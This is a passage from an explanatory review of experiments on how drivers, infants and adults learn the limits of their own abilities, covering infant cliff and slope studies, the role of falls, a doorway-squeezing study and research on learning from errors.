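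Instead, the low-grip group was slower than the high-grip group on normal tyres, and its lap times did not differ reliably from those of the normal-grip group. Yet its drivers were the most confident. After this test and a second one in a Formula 1 car, they agreed more strongly than the other groups that they had beaten the average driver in their own group. A difference in skill between the groups could not justify their higher confidence, because each man compared himself only with his own group. Across all 45 drivers, confidence after the second test was almost uncorrelated with fastest lap time (−0.05).

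The low-grip drivers may have become confident because the test, on normal tyres, was easier than their 40 minutes of practice in a car that slid. They were also less frustrated than the others, and de Groot and de Winter suggest that they settled into a comfortable speed, further from the limit. For the high-grip drivers, the car had suddenly become slippery. Eleven of the 15 spoiled their first lap on normal tyres, compared with 3 of the 15 low-grip drivers.

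Both groups seem to have misjudged the available grip because of their practice. The high-grip drivers expected too much and found out almost at once, while the low-grip drivers expected too little and had no mishaps that would reveal the error. The low-grip drivers' disadvantage was largest in the opening laps, and by the second test the groups' lap times no longer differed. A driver who takes a corner too slowly still gets some evidence that he could go faster, whereas a robot that never attempts a jump gets no evidence that it could make it.

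### Training meant to show drivers their limits

In 1996 the Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen compared two ways of training learner drivers to brake and swerve in an emergency. One group practised to become as skilled as possible. The other group's training aimed to show them that their skill in an emergency was limited and unpredictable. In later tests the two groups performed about equally well, but the first group rated its own skill higher.

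The groups had about the same skill, so the first group's higher ratings could not reflect better driving. This makes the result better evidence about accuracy than a drop in confidence alone. Gregersen concluded that skill training had produced more overestimation than insight training.

It is less clear whether such lessons last. In *Training for the unexpected*, Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026) analysed records and questionnaires from 2,372 Dutch drivers who had trained on simulators between 2008 and 2023. Some had received about four hours of training, including virtual crashes, in spotting and anticipating hazards. These drivers looked around better at intersections in a simulated test, needed fewer lessons on the road and were more likely to pass their driving test at the first attempt. But after they got their licences, their violations, errors and accidents were similar to those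 of other drivers, both in the first year and in the most recent one.

The study did not randomise drivers, and its control group was mainly people whose simulators did not offer the hazard training. The lead author works for the company that developed the training, which would be more worrying if the study had found a lasting benefit. The study measured how drivers said they drove, so their knowledge of their limits could have lasted without making them drive more safely. Drivers' ratings of their own competence predicted their later behaviour better than which training they had received.

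### Babies at the edge of a drop

Babies can't rate their confidence, so researchers infer it from what they attempt. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) placed infants at the edge of a platform and varied the drop from 0 to 90 centimetres. An experimenter stayed beside each infant to catch it. Sixteen experienced crawlers, aged 12 months, refused to crawl over drops too large for them. Seventeen new walkers of the same age repeatedly stepped over the edge, and they walked off the 90-centimetre drop, which was more than their own height, on half of the trials. Eighteen experienced walkers, aged 18 months, refused to walk off risky drops and found other ways down.

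The adults in that experiment always urged the infants to come, so the new walkers might just have been responding to encouragement. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016), in *Decisions at the Brink*, tested this with 30 infants. The researchers first measured each infant's limit, the largest drop it could manage on at least two out of three attempts. This limit averaged 12 centimetres for experienced crawlers, 5.4 for new walkers of the same age and 16.1 for experienced walkers. The infants' mothers then encouraged them on some trials and discouraged them on others.

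At drops 6 centimetres beyond their own limits, the new walkers tried to walk on 55% of trials when their mothers encouraged them and on 64% when their mothers discouraged them. Only ten new walkers took part, with one or two trials each per condition, and that is too little data to show a real difference. At 90 centimetres, discouragement reduced their attempts from 45% to 30%. The experienced crawlers rarely went over a risky drop, even with encouragement.

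The experienced walkers made better use of their mothers' advice, following it only at drops right at their limit and ignoring it when a drop was clearly safe or clearly too large. In an earlier experiment with slopes, experienced walkers in slippery Teflon-soled shoes also followed their mothers' advice on shallow slopes, as if they knew that their usual judgement no longer applied. Karasik and colleagues suggest that new walkers fail to recognise that they don't know what to do. A mentor can do little for a learner like that, so the algorithms that ask for help need a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations.

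### Starting again with each posture

The same pattern appears on slopes. In *Locomotor Experience and Use of Social Information Are Posture Specific*, Adolph, Tamis-LeMonda and colleagues (2008) tested 26 experienced crawlers and 25 new walkers, all 12 months old, on a carpeted ramp that could tilt up to 50 degrees. The steepest slope an infant could manage averaged 20 degrees for the crawlers and 12 for the walkers. The table shows how often the infants tried to crawl or walk down, averaged over trials with encouragement and trials with discouragement.

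| Slope | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| 4° | 92% | 99% |
| 10° shallower than the infant's limit | 75% | 97% |
| At the infant's limit | 33% | 89% |
| 10° steeper than the infant's limit | 15% | 75% |
| 50° | 2% | 58% |

The walkers had about as much crawling experience as the crawlers, roughly three months, but little more than one month of walking experience. If crawling had taught them a general fear of heights, or how steep a slope must be to be dangerous, they should have been as careful as the crawlers. They seem to have learned only about their bodies in one posture. Similarly, the nine-month-olds in Adolph's study of gaps judged well when sitting but fell when crawling.

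Infants who walk early could differ from other infants in ways unrelated to experience, and researchers can't assign babies to start walking. But an earlier study, which Adolph and colleagues summarise, followed the same infants from crawling to walking. In their first weeks of crawling, the infants plunged down steep slopes, and over the following weeks their attempts came to match their ability. When they began to walk, they made the same mistakes again, and their judgement improved only after more weeks of walking. During this period, the researchers tested some of them at the top of a 36-degree slope in both postures, one after the other. These infants avoided the slope when crawling but walked straight over the edge.

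It is also unlikely that new walkers knew the risk and didn't mind falling, because the same infant was careful when crawling and reckless when walking, on the same slope and with the same experimenter waiting to catch it.

Some older experiments had conflicting results. Most used the visual cliff, a sheet of strong glass over an apparent drop. In one, new walkers with crawling experience avoided a 130-centimetre drop, which suggested that caution carries over from crawling. Adolph and colleagues point out that this drop was deeper than theirs and more abrupt than a slope. Infants in the earlier test also got much less encouragement to cross, and an infant who leans on the glass can still change its mind without falling.

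### Careful crawlers may do more than they try

The experienced crawlers also erred, but on the side of caution. They refused a quarter of the slopes that were 10 degrees shallower than their limits. When their mothers discouraged them, their attempts on a nearly flat 4-degree slope fell from 98% to 75%, although they could all crawl down it easily. In the study that followed infants over time, some experienced crawlers began to avoid slopes they had crawled down successfully in earlier weeks.

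Their caution also made their ability harder to measure. To find each infant's limit, the researchers made the ramp steeper after a success and shallower after two unsuccessful trials in a row. They counted both refusals and falls as unsuccessful, so the estimate for an infant who never risked a fall could be below the infant's real limit. About 65% of the crawlers, compared with 36% of the walkers, sometimes succeeded on slopes slightly steeper than their estimated limits. If the real limits were higher, the crawlers were even more cautious than the table suggests.

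The results may also leave out some of the more fearful infants. The researchers excluded another 20 crawlers but only 6 walkers, nearly all for becoming too fussy to finish.

### What falls teach

Infants may become careful by learning from their falls, which are frequent. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) reports that new walkers fall 32 times an hour and experienced crawlers 17 times. But walkers also move around much more, so they fall less often per step, about once every 45 steps compared with once every 37 for crawlers.

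Few of these falls hurt. Infants are light, close to the ground and slow, and they usually land on their hands, legs or bottoms. *Walking and falling*, by Ossmy, Han and colleagues (2024), cites findings that infants return to play within two seconds of a fall, rarely cry and don't avoid the place where they fell. Most parents report that their child has never had a fall that left a mark or needed a call to a doctor.

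Infants can become careful without serious injury. Only one of the 26 crawlers in the slope study had ever needed a doctor after a fall, and only five had gone down a playground slide alone. They still judged the ramp well, so they must have learned something from everyday crawling that carried over to slopes.

It is less clear that infants learn from the falls themselves. Infants start to avoid drop-offs at around nine months, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Do Babies Learn to Be Wary of Heights?*, falling doesn't seem to explain the change. The review *The role of locomotion in psychological development* attributes this wariness largely to experience moving around. Infants get information about their balance from every step, including the many that don't end in a fall. Researchers can't ethically make some babies fall more than others to find out how much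 the falls add.

Ossmy and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged robot on paths that real infants had taken during play, with a penalty for falling that ranged from zero to 100 times the standard amount. Across 12,500 training runs, the robot walked farthest and best when falls had no penalty, and the advantage was greater on paths it had not practised. This supports the idea that falls with minor consequences help infants learn to walk. The study measured only how far and how well the robot walked, so it doesn't show that such falls help infants judge what they can do.

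Large falls are dangerous even though small falls at home do little harm. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda note that falling is a leading cause of injury and death in toddlers. Without someone to catch them, the new walkers at the 90-centimetre drop could have been badly hurt before they learned to avoid it.

Knowing one's own ability also doesn't protect against every danger. The review *Infant Drowning Prevention* describes an experiment by Burnay and colleagues with a gentle 10-degree slope into deep water. Of 77 infants, 62% went in until the water reached their chins, and those with more experience of crawling or walking were no more careful. In a different group of infants, who faced a sheer drop into the water, only 30% fell in. Most infants who can crawl can easily manage a 10-degree slope, so to avoid the danger they needed to know about deep water rather than how steep a slope they could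 manage.

### Squeezing through a doorway

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment in which researchers forbade some people to practise. In *Effectiveness of adults' spontaneous exploration while perceiving affordances for squeezing through doorways*, Labinger, Monson and Franchak (2018) gave 90 students a rigid backpack and asked them to judge the narrowest doorway they could squeeze through sideways. The backpack changed the limit of a familiar skill, so the students had to find the new one.

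Each student then saw 30 doorways of different widths and said whether they would fit through each. One group could walk up to the doorways, touch them and inspect them, but not try to squeeze through. A second group could also try squeezing through. A third could do the same and would earn five dollars if their judgement of the narrowest doorway they could fit through was accurate to within 2.5 centimetres. Finally, everybody had to make 15 attempts at doorways just above and below their limits. The table shows the average error in their judgements.

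| Group | At the start | After the 30 doorways | After 15 required attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not try to squeeze through | 8.7 cm | 8.6 cm | 3.3 cm |
| Could try | 7.6 cm | 5.3 cm | 3.4 cm |
| Could try, with a reward for accuracy | 8.0 cm | 5.1 cm | 2.3 cm |

The first group learned almost nothing about their limits from looking at, touching and walking up to the doorways, but their confidence rose slightly, from 5.0 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale. Once they had to make real attempts, their average error fell to about the second group's level. The restriction kept them from learning their limits while it lasted, but it did not make them worse at learning afterwards.

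The people who were free to practise didn't practise enough. They tried to squeeze through on only 34% of trials, although the worst that could happen was getting stuck. Eight of the 60 never tried, even though they knew they could. The reward had no detectable effect on how often people practised, and only 11 of the 30 people who could earn it did.

They did choose sensible times to practise, seldom trying doorways that were obviously too narrow and most often trying those close to or slightly wider than their limits, where they were also less confident. But they tried 63% to 68% of the doorways 2 to 6 centimetres wider than their limits and only 24% to 26% of those narrower by the same amount. Earlier experiments showed that five attempts can be enough to correct people's judgement if the attempts include both successes and failures. People in this study made about ten attempts on average,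 and some may have had too few failures.

Labinger and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to fail, were already too sure of themselves or found practice too much effort. Another possible reason is that people practised where they thought their limit was. The group that couldn't practise was least confident about doorways slightly wider than the true limit, as we would expect if many of them thought they needed more room than they did. Some people also made half-hearted attempts, putting a shoulder into the doorway and pulling it out again, so they learned little about whether the rest of their body would fit.

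People can learn some limits without practising the action itself. Earlier studies found that people wearing platform shoes could learn which seats they could still sit on without trying any of them. They learned this from the small movements of their bodies as they stood and looked. By wheeling themselves around the room, people new to a wheelchair learned which barriers they could roll under. When a safe action gives this much information, banning risky attempts does little to stop people learning their limits. In the doorway study, however, people who couldn't practise tried many other ways to judge their limits, and none made their judgement more accurate.

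### When errors do not help

People also have to be able to learn from their errors. Labinger and colleagues cite a study in which children aged four to seven practised appropriately at the doorway, but their judgement did not improve afterwards.

Metcalfe's *Learning from errors* (2017) reviews experiments on classroom learning, which suggest that making errors helps people learn when corrective feedback follows, including an analysis of the reasoning behind the mistake. People are especially likely to correct an error if they were confident it was right. Metcalfe recommends letting students make mistakes when little is at stake so that they perform better when a lot is. A fall or a jammed backpack provides some corrective feedback automatically, although it may not show what caused the failure. A wrong answer provides none unless somebody marks it, and repeating it may only make it more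 familiar.

Metcalfe limits the claim to "neurologically typical students". In 1994, Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson showed that people with amnesia remembered words better when they were given the right answer at once than when they first had to guess. One explanation is that a wrong guess leaves a trace in memory, but people with amnesia can't remember that it was wrong, so they tend to repeat it. The study tested memory for words, not judgement of one's own abilities. Someone with amnesia might still learn a skill well through practice that prevents errors, but would need another way to find the limits of that skill.
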